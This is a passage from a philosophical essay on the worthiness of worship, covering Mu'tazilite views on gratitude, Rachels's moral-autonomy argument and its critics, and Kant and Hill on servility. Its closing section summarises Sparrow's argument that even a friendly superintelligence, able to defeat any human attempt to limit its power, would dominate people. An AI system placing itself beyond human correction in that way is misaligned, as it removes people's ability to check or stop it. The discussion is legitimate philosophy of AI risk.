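The Mu'tazilites also disagreed about how much gratitude demands. Al-Ka'bi (d. 931), who led the school in Baghdad, taught that we thank God by obeying his law. He held that we know by reason that we should thank God, but need revelation to learn how to thank a being who needs nothing. In his view, obedience does not earn a reward, because it is only part of the thanks we owe God, which we could never give in full. The Jewish philosopher Saadia Gaon (d. 942) argued similarly that we owe a benefactor a good deed if he needs one and thanks if he does not. On his account, prophets then teach us that our thanks to God should take the form of prayer.

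Their rivals in Basra thought gratitude consists only in acknowledging a benefit and respecting the giver, mostly in thought and speech, so it could not require anything as burdensome as fasting or holy war. They also observed that God gives people very unequal benefits but imposes the same law on all of them.

The Basrans also argued from the Baghdad school's own belief that God must do whatever is best for his creatures. If he was obliged to benefit us, they said, we may praise him for it but owe him no gratitude. The Baghdadis answered that the Basrans themselves thanked God for things they thought he was obliged to do, such as rewarding the obedient. The Basrans replied that God has these obligations only because he freely chose to create people and make them morally responsible. Most later Mu'tazilites sided with the Basrans, although the gratitude theory has remained popular among the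 Zaydi Shi'a of Yemen.

The same argument applies to Marilyn McCord Adams's view. If God is obliged to make every life good on the whole, then on the Basran principle we owe him no thanks for doing so. She would have to say, as the Basrans did, that God was free not to create anyone.

### What gratitude requires

In *On Benefits*, the Roman philosopher Seneca argued that a benefit consists in the giver's intention, not the thing given. Segal (2025) likewise says in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed* that we tend to feel gratitude when others benefit us out of good will. So a benefactor normally has to be able to act and have intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gratitude* discusses a prospector who finds gold on a mountain and says he is grateful to the mountain. He has good reason to be glad, but he owes the mountain nothing.

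We also don't seem to owe people gratitude for giving us what isn't theirs. On this account, we owe gratitude for a real benefit that someone gave us for our own sake and was entitled to give. A captor who feeds his prisoners well could fail any of these conditions.

Suppose a captor is fond of his prisoners and buys them excellent meals with his own money, but they would have eaten just as well at home. If we count the captivity along with the meals, he has made them worse off, so he has not benefited them.

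Now suppose the prisoners would have starved in a famine at home. They are better off in their captor's prison, but he feeds them only because healthy captives sell for more. Seneca mentions such a man and equates him with a farmer who feeds his cattle.

Finally, suppose the captor saves them from the famine out of kindness, but buys the food with money he stole from them. He has done them some good, but the food was not his to give. The condition that a benefit must be the benefactor's to give is less certain than the other two, because starving people may well feel grateful to a thief who feeds them, especially if he robbed someone else.

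Seneca also says that nobody incurs a debt by accepting what he was not free to refuse. This rule would release the prisoners in all three cases from debt, but it would also release everyone from any debt to God for creating them. It is probably too strict, because small children cannot refuse their parents' care, and most people think those children may later owe their parents thanks for it.

Some modern philosophers agree with the Basrans that we owe no gratitude to people for doing what they were obliged to do. *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology* attributes this view to A. John Simmons and Robert C. Roberts, and reports survey evidence that it conflicts with how most people understand gratitude. If Simmons and Roberts are right, a captor who has a duty to feed his captives is owed no gratitude for doing so, whatever his motives.

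Believers usually think that God has nothing to gain from us, so he easily meets the condition that a gift be for the recipient's sake. Russell's creator fails it, because he made human beings for his own amusement. A being that could destroy us but doesn't is not necessarily a benefactor either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks we should be grateful to people for not harming us, but only under certain conditions, such as when their restraint goes beyond duty or takes effort.

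A benefactor can meet all the conditions and still not be owed worship. If a guard pities the prisoners and secretly shares his rations with them, they may owe him their lives, but they do not owe him worship, even if he feeds them for thirty years. If God's gifts make worship a duty, something about God or his gifts must set them apart from even the greatest human kindness.

### If we were the creators

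Swinburne's argument sets God apart as the source of all being. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, proposes a test of how much being someone's creator contributes to a duty of worship. Suppose people created an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Brecka means something far beyond today's language models. We would be its makers and might also sustain the digital world it lived in, which may be as close as humans could come to God's position. If we think the AGI would have no duty to worship us, this is some evidence that a duty to worship God does not come from his having created us. Conversely, Brecka points out, someone who is sure that we owe God worship as our creator has some reason to think the AGI would owe worship to us.

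Most people will probably find it absurd that a machine should worship its programmers, but they could have several reasons. Brecka notes that human beings, unlike God, are not perfectly good. And if a company built the AGI only to sell its services, it would be in the same position as Seneca's captor. A fairer test would imagine people who gave an AGI a good life purely for the AGI's sake. The AGI might then owe them thanks, as children may owe their parents, but worship still seems too much.

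Swinburne could reply that these people would not be the source of all being, since they would only have arranged materials they found in a universe they did not make. If God made that universe, the AGI would depend on him as much as we do and should worship him instead. This reply is consistent, but Swinburne would be conceding that someone can deliberately and kindly create a thinking being without deserving its worship. His argument then depends, like Geach's, on God being the source of everything, though it also requires God to be our benefactor, which Russell's creator is not.

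## The argument that worship gives up moral autonomy

The views discussed so far disagree about which quality makes a being worthy of worship, but they all assume that some quality could. The American philosopher James Rachels denied this. He argued that to worship someone is to promise to obey them in everything, and that nobody should make this promise to anyone, however powerful, good or generous they are. He concluded that there is no God, because anything properly called God would have to deserve worship.

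Rachels set out the argument in *God and Human Attitudes* (1971) and revised it in 1997 as *God and Moral Autonomy*. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), Danaher praises its simplicity. A critic who uses it doesn't have to explain why God's power, knowledge and goodness each fail to merit worship.

### Accepting a role

The argument starts from Rachels's comparison between worship and the investiture of a prince, who swears to be the queen's "liege man of life and limb". If the prince puts his own interests ahead of the queen's, he violates the role he accepted, just as a father violates his by neglecting his children. Someone who accepts the role of God's child must be able to violate that role too, and Rachels asks how.

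He thinks the role depends on factual beliefs, such as the belief that an all-powerful creator knows our thoughts, cares for us and may punish us. To explain how such beliefs can shape a whole life, he describes a pacifist called McBlank, who went to jail rather than join the army in the Second World War and was still protesting against war in old age, during the Gulf War. McBlank knows nothing about war that other people don't, but what he knows determines how he lives and sees himself. A worshipper's beliefs about God do the same for her.

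Followers of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein would object to calling these beliefs factual. Wittgenstein suggested that someone who thinks about a Last Judgement and someone who never does may live by different pictures of life without contradicting each other. Rachels replies that most believers would feel contradicted by a sceptic who denied there would be a Last Judgement. People who lose their faith also usually think they are now denying what they used to assert.

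In a note, he adds that his account also covers the worship of Satan. If we replace the beliefs about God with beliefs about Satan, the worshipper commits herself to being Satan's servant. So on his account devil worship, which Bayne and Nagasawa found hard to classify, is worship in the full sense, because the commitment to serve makes it worship even if the worshipper doesn't have a good opinion of the one she serves.

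### Abraham and the title of God

Rachels uses two stories from Genesis to explain how someone could violate the role of God's child. In one, God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham is about to kill Isaac when God stops him. Genesis presents this as a test, which Abraham passes. Rachels points out that Abraham could have failed only by disobeying, so the temptation he had to resist was to follow his own wishes and sense of right and wrong.

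In the other story, God intends to destroy the wicked cities of Sodom and Gomorrah. Abraham persuades him to spare them if they contain fifty righteous people, then bargains the number down in stages to ten. But he keeps apologising, saying that he is only dust and ashes and begging God not to be angry. Rachels infers that Abraham knew he was acting inappropriately, because God's subject cannot set his own judgement against God's.

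This is a doubtful reading of the story. Abraham speaks humbly, but he holds God to a moral standard when he asks whether the judge of all the earth will not do what is right. God accepts every number Abraham proposes and never rebukes him.

Rachels also makes a more abstract argument, which starts from the claim that "God" is a title, like "president of the United States", rather than a name, like "Richard Nixon". It is a truth of logic that Nixon can veto legislation if he is president, but not that Nixon can veto legislation. Similarly, whoever holds the title "God" must be all-powerful, perfectly wise and perfectly good. Rachels thinks the title also carries unlimited authority, so anyone who recognises a being as God is already committed to obeying it. He calls it "at bottom a truth of logic" that people may not judge, challenge, defy or disobey God.

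On this view, great power cannot make a being God. We might confirm that an all-powerful being existed and still have to decide whether to give it the place in our lives that the title "God" involves. Rachels says that even someone who admits that a being is all-powerful and all-wise can question whether she owes it unlimited obedience.

However, the comparison with other titles does not show that God's claim to obedience is unlimited. I can recognise someone as my king and still refuse to carry out a massacre for him. Rachels acknowledges that kings have less authority than God would, but a believer could say that God's perfect goodness limits his authority too.

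### The argument and its hidden premise

The argument has two premises:

1. Anything that is God must be a fitting object of worship.
2. Nothing could be a fitting object of worship, because to worship is to give up being an autonomous moral agent.
3. So nothing can be God.

Rachels defines an autonomous moral agent as someone who acts on principles that she can conscientiously approve on reflection. He traces the idea from Plato to Kant. Such a person may take moral advice, and may even follow it blindly when she is ignorant, inexperienced or short of time. But she can't adopt a general policy of doing whatever someone else tells her, or set aside her own judgement when she is reasonably confident of it. This holds whether the authority is the law, social custom or God.

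Most theists will accept the premise that God must be a fitting object of worship. Someone could deny it and say that a perfect creator exists whom nobody ought to worship. This would avoid the conclusion that God does not exist, but it would concede that nothing is worthy of worship. The other premise is therefore the important one, and it contains several claims.

Rachels's argument depends on what Ruloff (2025), in *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God*, calls the total submission thesis. According to this thesis, if God commands a worshipper to do something at a certain time, she must set aside her own beliefs and moral convictions and automatically do it. A worshipper who doesn't make this commitment has not given up anything Rachels considers essential to moral agency. Rachels also has to show that the commitment destroys autonomy, that nobody should ever give up their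 autonomy, and that a being nobody should ever worship isn't worthy of worship.

### Five objections that Rachels considers

Rachels considers the possibility that God commands us only to live by our own consciences, so that God and conscience would never conflict. He replies that this would merely be a fortunate accident, because the worshipper would still have committed herself to giving up her moral agency if God required it. A person who swears to do anything a gangster asks has done something wrong even if the gangster never asks for anything.

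The most important objection Rachels considers appeals to God's goodness. A perfectly good God would command only what is right, so people who obeyed him would only be doing what they should do anyway. Rachels answers that only a perfectly good being can hold the title "God", so we have to find out whether a being is perfectly good before we can call it God. That includes judging whether its commands are right. We therefore can't stop judging a command on the grounds that God gave it. If our best judgement is that the command is wrong, we have a good reason to deny that the commander is God.

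In a note, he admits that nobody could examine everything such a being had ever done or commanded, so we would have to treat its perfect goodness as a hypothesis. If we had seen it do many good things and nothing evil, we could accept the hypothesis, and later observations might confirm or refute it.

This admission weakens the reply a little, because a well-confirmed hypothesis can still be reasonable to believe after one observation that seems to count against it. If a doctor's advice has been right for twenty years, one puzzling prescription more likely means that I have missed something than that she is incompetent. Likewise, we could give a being with a long record of goodness the benefit of the doubt over a command that seemed slightly unfair, though hardly over a command to kill a child.

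Still, the believer who reasons like this is weighing evidence, so Rachels is right that moral judgement comes first. But it is not clear that this helps his argument. If a sensible believer keeps asking whether the being she worships is good enough to be God, she has not given up her moral autonomy by worshipping it.

Another objection is that sin has corrupted our consciences, so we should distrust them and do what God says. Rachels replies that we could discover this corruption only by knowing that some acts are required and that our consciences fail to tell us so, which is the kind of knowledge we supposedly lack. Even someone who learned all her duties from a being's revelation would have to judge for herself that whatever that being requires is right.

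That refutes the view that our moral judgement is worthless, but not the more modest view that it is unreliable in certain cases, such as when our own interests are involved. A man who sees well enough close up can tell from this that his eyesight is poor at a distance, and he can have good reasons to rely on a friend who sees better.

Other believers hold that conscience is the voice of God, so that we obey God by following it. In the 1971 version, Rachels cites Geach, who thought that God makes his law known to people, even atheists, when they work out that a practice is generally undesirable. Rachels complains that God would then be tricking us, because we would think we were governing ourselves while he manipulated our thoughts. And if God were informing us of what is right, we could presumably have discovered it without him.

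Geach could accept that we can discover much of God's law by ordinary reasoning, since he held that we know lying to be bad without any revelation. And if God has only given us the ability to reason, it does not follow that he manipulates us. But the proposal covers only the commands we discover through our own reasoning, so it would not have helped Abraham, whose reasoning conflicted with what God ordered him to do.

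The last of the five objections is that a being can be worthy of worship without being someone we should worship. Mrs Brown may be worthy of a marriage proposal, but nobody should propose to her, because she is already married. Seaman Jones may deserve a medal even though there are reasons not to give him one. Similarly, there might be a God who is worthy of worship but whom we should only love, respect and honour, because worshipping him would interfere with our lives as moral agents. Rachels answers that in other circumstances it would be right to propose to Mrs Brown or give Jones his medal, but there are no circumstances in which anyone should worship. He concludes that the idea of a fitting object of worship is empty.

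This answer commits the moralistic fallacy that D'Arms and Jacobson describe, because some being might be worthy of worship even if it would always be wrong to worship.

Rachels has a better answer, although he does not use it here. Earlier in the essay, he says that to call a being worthy of worship is to recognise it as having an unqualified claim on our obedience. Worship would then represent its object as having unlimited authority over us. If no being could have such authority, worship would always misrepresent its object, as fear misrepresents a harmless spider as dangerous, and so would be unfitting as well as wrong. But this version of the argument relies even more heavily on the total submission thesis, because the claim to obedience must be part of how worship represents its object.

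### Whether God's commands could conflict with conscience

In *Reply to Professor Rachels* (1972), Robert Oakes thought the objection from God's goodness defeated the argument. A perfectly good being cannot command anything wrong, so a worshipper's duty to obey could never conflict with her duty to do right.

In a longer reply, *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy*, the philosopher Philip Quinn (1975) argues that Rachels's argument is unsound and that the worry behind it is fairly easy to remove. Roberts explains in *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion*, a review of Quinn's collected papers, that Quinn starts from the possibility that God gives no commands, or only commands that an autonomous person could accept in good conscience. Rachels would say that a believer who checks each command against her own moral views obeys only conditionally, and so is not truly worshipping. Quinn thinks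 this confuses a condition for obeying God with a condition for believing that a command came from God.

A soldier might be ready to carry out any order from his general and still check that a message really came from headquarters, because unconditional obedience doesn't require him to believe that every message is genuine. But the soldier can check the signature without considering whether the order is right, whereas the believer treats the content of a command as evidence of who sent it. If she rejects every command she thinks is wrong, her promise to obey God in everything is rather empty, because it will never make her act against her conscience.

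Quinn also considers the reply that God could command anything, including that we give up our autonomy. He answers that a theist can deny this, because God is by definition morally perfect. Rachels relies on the same definition when he says that only a perfectly good being can be God, so it is hard for him to object.

The story of Isaac remains difficult, because Abraham had reason to think both that God had commanded him to kill his son and that doing so was wrong. One solution, which Kant favoured, is to deny that the command came from God. Quinn cites Kant's remark that Abraham should have been certain that he ought not to kill his good son, but uncertain that the voice was God's, even if it rang out from heaven.

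The other solution is for Abraham to conclude that he was mistaken in thinking the killing was wrong. Quinn argues that if Abraham obeys because he judges that his moral sense has misled him, he still acts autonomously. This is true in a sense, since he has reached his own conclusion, but a person can do that and still commit an atrocity. Most people would be much more alarmed by this Abraham than by one who refused, which suggests that autonomy is not the only thing at stake.

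Quinn later became less sure that duties to God and moral duties could never conflict. In a 1986 paper, he argued that someone could have an absolute religious duty to obey a divine command and an equally absolute moral duty not to, and could be justified in believing this. He called such a case a Kierkegaardian conflict, after the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who wrote about Abraham in *Fear and Trembling*. Quinn said that in Abraham's position he would always conclude that the command was not divine, but he wondered whether this was only because he was the product of an incredulous culture. In an essay on the ethics of Robert Merrihew Adams, who thinks God never commanded Abraham to kill Isaac, Quinn (2002) again argued that Adams had not shown his view to be better than the view that the killing would not have been wrong.

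If such conflicts are possible, Rachels's worry remains partly justified. A believer may be able to avoid the conflict by doubting the command, but Quinn's 1986 paper implies that doubting it is not always reasonable.

*Worship and Moral Autonomy* (1988) distinguishes Oakes's reply from Quinn's. Oakes holds that a perfectly good being cannot command what is wrong. Quinn, on this reading, holds that such a being cannot command what the recipient has good reason to think is wrong. The claims differ because people can have good reasons to believe something false. An all-knowing being might rightly command an act whose justification we could not see, and in that case only Quinn's claim would guarantee that we could obey with a clear conscience. But Quinn's claim is harder to defend, because a good parent sometimes has to tell a child to do something the child thinks is unfair, and may not have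 time to explain.

The same article points out that "moral agent" can mean someone who is able to act morally or someone who actually does. If Abraham had killed Isaac and this had been wrong, he would have failed to act morally but kept the ability to do so. Rachels speaks of abandoning one's role as a moral agent, which sounds like losing that ability permanently. A single act of obedience against one's conscience is bad, but it isn't a permanent loss of the ability, because a worshipper who obeyed once might refuse the next time.

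Coulter (1989), in *Moral Autonomy and Divine Commands*, considers the argument as an objection to divine command theories, which say that God's commands create our duties. As Coulter states it, other beings owe unconditional obedience to any being worthy of worship, but autonomous human beings can't owe this to anyone, so no possible situation contains both autonomous human beings and a being worthy of worship. A single possible situation containing both would refute the argument. Coulter therefore defends a thesis about only some possible worlds, and admits that this thesis would fail if a divine command theory had to be true in all possible worlds or none.

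Coulter also observes that arbitrary choices are not always irrational. A donkey standing between two equally good stacks of hay does better to choose one for no reason than to starve. A believer could say the same about some divine commands. If people need a weekly day of rest and any day would do, God might choose one arbitrarily, and nobody would have a moral objection. An arbitrary command can therefore be harmless, but Rachels is concerned with commands like the one to Abraham.

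### What autonomy requires

Some philosophers, such as Jeffrie Murphy in *Kantian Autonomy and Divine Commands* (1987), instead deny that obeying God in everything would take away our autonomy. He thinks autonomy is more plausibly understood as deciding what we ought to do by considering the best moral reasons available to us, and then acting on that decision. He says it cannot mean doing whatever we want, or following any idea of what is rational, however careless, and that nobody should mind if God's commands conflict with that.

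On this view, someone who accepts a divine command theory can obey God autonomously, because she thinks God's command is the best possible moral reason. Murphy concludes that Rachels begs the question by assuming such a command could not be a decisive reason.

Murphy's point is fair within its limits, and he acknowledges that it does not show any divine command theory to be true. But such a theory makes it harder to answer Rachels's point about how to check whether a being deserves to be called God. If only God's command makes something right, we can't use the rightness of a being's commands as evidence that the being is God. Russell's cruel creator might claim that his commands were right by definition. The believer then needs some other way to tell that this creator is not God, perhaps by looking at what he does instead of what he commands.

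*Normative Reasons, Epistemic Autonomy, and Accountability to God* (Rickabaugh, 2023) presents critics like Rachels with a dilemma. If moral reasons depend on our own desires or attitudes, their objection loses its force. If moral facts are objective, they limit our autonomy whether or not God exists, so atheists who believe in objective morality have the same problem.

A moral fact, such as that cruelty is wrong, constrains what I may do, but I can think about why it is true and reject bad arguments for it. This makes it somewhat different from the kind of authority Rachels objects to obeying, whose commands I may not question. He doesn't claim that autonomous people make up morality for themselves.

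Rickabaugh describes a related argument by the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith, who drew on Jean Piaget's research on moral development. Piaget thought that children between about five and nine treat their parents' rules as unbreakable without understanding what the rules are for, and that they later learn to assess the reasons behind them. Nowell-Smith concluded that a morality of obedience to God is infantile because it keeps adults at the earlier stage. Believers who think about what God's commands are for can reply that they have left that stage, but a believer who accepts the total submission thesis has to act as if she were still in it.

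Even Kant did not reject every kind of obedience to God. According to Hare's *Kant on Recognizing Our Duties as God's Commands*, Kant objected to deriving morality from God's will but also said we should recognise our duties as God's commands. Hare uses this to develop an idea of "autonomous submission". In Kant's version, a person first recognises a duty and can then regard it as God's command too, so she never has to choose between God and her own judgement.

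### Deferring to an expert

Scott Aikin restated Rachels's case in *The Problem of Worship* (2010). According to Ruloff, Aikin says worship is "all in", meaning that it involves complete dependence on God and unconditional obedience, and that resisting one of God's commands is a sin. But moral agents have to think things through, do what they judge to be right, and be responsible for what they do.

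In *Can a worship-worthy agent command others to worship it?*, Choo (2022) defends the idea that God can command worship, partly by replying to Aikin and Rachels. He begins with the philosopher C. Stephen Evans's suggestion that God could leave us room to make decisions by giving only a few general commands. If God tells us to help the poor, we still have to decide whom to help, when and how. Choo sees that this won't satisfy Rachels and Aikin, because even a general command could conflict with what someone believes is right.

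Choo's main reply is that a worshipper regards God as a moral authority who can create duties, or at least as an expert who knows what is right and commands accordingly. When a command contradicts her moral views, she changes those views and then does what she believes is right, so she keeps her autonomy. Choo notes that Rachels and Aikin themselves allow us to defer to people who know more than we do.

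This point has some merit. Pilots flying in cloud learn to trust their instruments over their own sense of balance, because they can feel level when they are turning. A pilot who insisted on trusting his own senses might kill his passengers, and nobody would admire his independence. If a perfectly reliable moral guide existed, we might likewise not admire the independence of someone who harmed others because she preferred to rely on her own judgement.

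Ruloff answers that deference to experts is always conditional. When a doctor tells a patient to give up smoking, the patient can ask why and expect an explanation. A convicted man can ask the judge to justify the sentence. Aikin likewise says that people who defer can check the facts later or complain. But under the total submission thesis, a worshipper can't ask God for a justification before she obeys, so these ordinary cases don't support unconditional obedience to God.

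Choo anticipated part of this. He says that although the concept of worship may require unconditional obedience, the decision to worship is conditional. People use their own moral judgement to decide whether a being is worthy of worship, and they owe it obedience only as long as they judge it worthy. Ruloff finds this reply baffling, because the issue is whether a worshipper may ask for reasons once she has submitted, not whether she had reasons to submit.

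Choo's reply has a more serious problem. He says that a worshipper stops owing obedience if she comes to believe that the being is not worthy of worship. One of the main ways she could discover this is by noticing that its commands are wrong. But if she revises her moral beliefs to fit each new command, she will never notice. A being that wanted to corrupt her would only need to win her trust first. To avoid this, she has to keep some of her moral beliefs fixed and test the commands against them, as a pilot stops trusting an altimeter that shows the plane underground. But then she does not accept the total submission thesis.

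Ruloff goes too far in concluding that the argument against worship is sound. If Choo's comparison with experts fails, that removes one reason for thinking that worship is compatible with autonomy, but there may be others. Ruloff also takes the total submission thesis from Aikin and Rachels without defending it, so he establishes only that worship undermines autonomy if it requires total submission.

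Choo does not have to accept the thesis either. He says worship involves gratitude, praise, awe, reverence, love and regarding the object as maximally great, but he does not mention obedience.

### Whether worship includes total submission

*Worship, Excellence, and Intrinsic Value* defends a version of the view that worship is mainly adoration, which consists of awe, love and praise for a being the worshipper considers far above her. Adoring someone does not commit us to obeying them in everything. A music student can love her teacher, be in awe of him and know that she will never play as well as he does, and still refuse to help him cheat on his taxes.

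Rachels would say that the worshipper's commitment comes first and that praise, which gives God the honour due to his position, is secondary. But an animist who worships a tree may never receive an order from it, and it would be odd to conclude that she is not worshipping. People can also obey completely without worshipping, as terrified subjects obey a dictator. Unconditional obedience therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for worship, although it may be part of some kinds.

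A believer could also separate obedience from worship, as Mark Murphy does when he distinguishes worship from allegiance. On his account, Rachels has an argument against unlimited allegiance, but a perfect being could be worthy of worship even if no one owed it obedience.

Religious practice gives Rachels some support. Jews, Christians and Muslims consider obedience to God central. The word "Islam" means submission, and Christians pray that God's will be done. Many believers admire Abraham for being ready to sacrifice Isaac. The Ash'arite theologians thought that God's commands create our duties, so they would have seen no independent moral standard by which to question those commands.

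But there is at least as much evidence that worshippers can keep their moral autonomy. Moses argues with God after the Israelites make the golden calf, and God relents. Job accuses God of injustice, and God says afterwards that Job has spoken rightly of him. Several psalms complain that God has abandoned his people, and congregations still recite them. Sagi argues in *Morality and Religion* that Jewish tradition mostly treats morality as autonomous. The Mu'tazilites held a similar view.

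Adams's criticism of gods modelled on kings also applies to Rachels's comparison of worship to the investiture. A queen needs loyal princes because she has rivals, but God has none, so what Rachels concludes from the ceremony may be true of monarchy more than of worship.

If a man told his congregation that God had ordered him to kill his son, almost all of them would try to stop him, and few would first ask how clearly he had heard the voice. They might still say that God must be obeyed in everything, but the wrongness of the order would convince them that it had not come from God.

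Most religious practice seems to combine adoration with a great deal of obedience, which believers give because they trust that God is good. Rachels's argument has little force against such practice. It is much stronger against communities that accept the total submission thesis, especially if a leader or a text is the final authority on what God has commanded and members may not ask whether it is right.

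The argument is strongest when the being is not known to be good. Oakes and Quinn can answer that a perfectly good God would never command an atrocity, but that answer does not apply to a being distinguished only by its power. Someone who promised always to obey such a being would be promising to do wrong if the being commanded it.

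## The objection that bowing to a superior offends human dignity

Rachels objects to worship because he thinks it commits the worshipper to obey. But a woman might worship a god who never gives orders by lying face down before its statue every morning and telling it that she is nothing. She has made no promises, so she can still follow her own conscience, but many people would feel that she is degrading herself. If they are right, and if all worship involves something like this, worship is objectionable even when it doesn't require obedience.

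### Kant on kneeling

Kant makes this objection in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He lists precepts for protecting one's dignity, such as not becoming anyone's slave, not letting others trample on one's rights, and not flattering or begging. He adds that kneeling or grovelling on the ground, even to show reverence for heavenly things, is "contrary to human dignity".

Kant thinks that as animals we have little importance, and that intelligence only gives us a higher price than other animals. He thinks our dignity, which is beyond any price, comes from our capacity to recognise the moral law and act on it. Bacin (2013), in *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being*, explains that this is why Kant can regard all persons as equal in moral status, even though they differ in intelligence and other abilities.

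Kant approves of the humility people feel when they honestly compare themselves with the moral law and see how far they fall short of it. The comparison also raises their self-esteem, because the law comes from their own reason. But he rejects the humility of comparing oneself with other persons, and says we have no duty to think little of ourselves beside any finite being, even a seraph, one of the highest angels. He considers it worse to belittle oneself to win someone's favour, because this is hypocritical as well as degrading. Earlier moralists had treated flattery as a wrong to the person flattered. According to Bacin, Kant sees it mainly as a wrong to the flatterer herself, because she lets another person's opinion replace the moral law as her standard.

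It is less clear why this should rule out kneeling to God, who is not a finite being. Kant's stated reason is that the person who kneels humbles himself before an idol he has made, not before an ideal that his reason gives him. Bacin takes him to mean that humbling oneself before religious symbols is wrong if it expresses devotion to an idol instead of an awareness of falling short of an ideal. On this reading, a woman does nothing wrong if she kneels because she is aware of how much better God is than she is. But Kant's sentence seems to imply that her kneeling is wrong. Perhaps he thought that kneeling encourages people to picture God as a king in the room with them.

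Kant also says in this passage that it is beneath our dignity to cry out in pain, so his standards of dignified behaviour are stricter than most people's. The meaning of a gesture depends on convention, as Rachels's example of the prince and the egg shows. A man who kneels to propose marriage does not degrade himself. If there is something wrong with kneeling in worship, it must be the attitude that goes with it.

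### What makes someone servile

In his 1973 essay *Servility and self-respect*, the American philosopher Thomas Hill tries to explain what is wrong with servility. This is hard to do because servile people often sacrifice only their own interests, so nobody else seems to have a right to complain. Hill's best-known example is a wife devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers and willingly moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

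Hill does not think it is wrong to serve someone devotedly. He thinks the wife is servile because she does not appreciate that she has the same basic rights as her husband. She may be unaware of these rights, or know about them but value them too little. According to Stark's summary in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (1997), Hill holds that this failure violates a duty to oneself. His argument is roughly that anyone who respects morality must respect the rights it gives people, including their own.

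On this account, a hostage who kneels because her captor has a gun is not servile, since she knows that he has no right to make her kneel. Neither is a music student who knows she will never play as well as her teacher. In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill distinguishes the basic respect everyone deserves from the respect people earn through special merits. Someone who has no special merits may think poorly of herself without misunderstanding her rights. Similarly, a worshipper can believe that God is immeasurably better than she is and still know that she has rights.

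But worshippers often go further than this. The speaker in Psalm 22 says he is a worm and not a man. Kant warned that someone who makes himself a worm cannot complain when people step on him, but the speaker does complain. He opens the psalm by asking why God has abandoned him, which suggests he thinks he still has some claim on God. The speaker in Psalm 8 asks why God should care about human beings at all, then says God has crowned them with glory and honour. People who pray this way rank themselves far below God but do not think they are worthless.

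Other worshippers may be servile. Suppose a man believes that God could torture him for fun without wronging him, and praises God for this. On Hill's account, whether the man is servile depends on whether people have any rights against God. Hobbes thought God's irresistible power gave God the right to afflict even the innocent, so Hobbes would accept the man's belief. Job thought God owed him an explanation. Most people will side with Job, at least about torture, but even if they are right, this shows only that worship like the man's is servile.

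### Bowing as service

Avital Hazony Levi answers Kant and Rachels more directly in *Worship*. She agrees that nobody should surrender all their judgement, but she denies that bowing in the Hebrew Bible requires this. When people bow, they cover their eyes and expose their backs, which makes them aware of how little they can see and do alone. But they also present themselves and their strengths for inspection, and offer to use those strengths for someone else's purposes.

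Whether bowing to a superior is degrading depends on what a servant does. Hazony Levi points out that a king cannot govern alone and needs people who will act on their own initiative. When Abraham sends a servant to find a wife for Isaac, the servant has to decide how to choose her and persuade her to come. In Exodus, the Israelites leave Pharaoh's service to serve God, who gives them a reason to accept him by reminding them that he freed them. A just king also cares how his subjects treat each other, so someone who serves him well must take responsibility for other people. Hazony Levi concludes that bowing to a just God elevates a person.

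Hazony Levi thinks the same can be true of bowing to a just human leader. The Hebrew Bible uses one verb for bowing to God and to people, although the King James translators wrote "worship" only when the bow was to God. She therefore rejects the uniqueness thesis. On her view, God is the ultimate but not the only object of worship, and people may bow to a ruler who serves justice. This would explain why Mordecai, in the book of Esther, is right not to bow to the king's minister Haman, who responds by plotting to kill all the Jews.

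Her defence works only if the superior is just. If rituals form attitudes rather than express them, as she argues, kneeling to a tyrant would gradually make people his willing servants, and Kant's warning would matter even more.

It is also unclear what counts as service. The Biblical Mind's *Bowing in the Service of God*, a shorter version of Hazony Levi's argument, lists the Babylonian king Nebuchadnezzar among God's servants because he destroyed a corrupt kingdom. But he was pursuing his own conquests, and being useful to God did not elevate him. A servant's dignity must therefore come from understanding and sharing the master's aims. Adams would add that God does not need servants, whereas Hazony Levi thinks God needs human help to bring about justice.

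### Greatness and closeness

Many believers hope to be God's friends as well as his servants. In her chapter *Worship*, Eleonore Stump asks whether they can be both. Judaism and Christianity describe the relationship God wants with people as intimate and joyful, but worship seems to involve recognising how far above us God is. Stump examines how Aquinas and the Protestant reformer John Calvin understood worship, and argues that the answer affects how we should understand a person's true self.

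Calvin and Aquinas both emphasise the distance between God and human beings. Calvin begins his *Institutes* by saying that people do not realise how lowly they are until they compare themselves with God's majesty. Aquinas says that we kneel to show our weakness compared with God, and lie flat to show that we are nothing of ourselves. But he thinks that God gains nothing from worship and that it is for our own good, because submitting to something higher perfects us, as sunlight perfects the air. He also describes the love of God as a kind of friendship, although Aristotle had thought the gods were too far above us to be our friends. Calvin defines piety as reverence joined with love.

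"Nothing of ourselves" means that we owe whatever we are to God, not that we are worthless. If the woman lying before the statue means this, her opinion of human beings may be as high as the one in Psalm 8. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Maria Beer Vuco of Oxford likewise thinks worship can include both God's majesty and the closeness of a personal relationship.

The idea of a true self could also help answer Kant. If people become most fully themselves by being united with God, bowing to him brings them closer to what they really are. But a dictator can also tell his subjects that they will find their true selves by serving him. Before people believe this about anyone, they need to know that he is good and wants what is good for them.

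### The kind master

Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think that even a good master's servants are unfree, because they still have a master. Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading contemporary defender, holds that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not he ever does. Interference is arbitrary if the people it affects have no control over it. On this view, a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

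Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to superintelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, so that it would care about human interests. Sparrow argues that we would not be free even if they succeeded. A superintelligence that interfered only for our benefit would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, and we would be like pets with a kind owner.

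A superintelligence might ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if the government has to justify itself to its citizens and they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them. In the last resort, they must be able to overthrow it. But people who worry about superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Even if it never wanted to harm us, it would be able to, so we would still depend on its goodwill.

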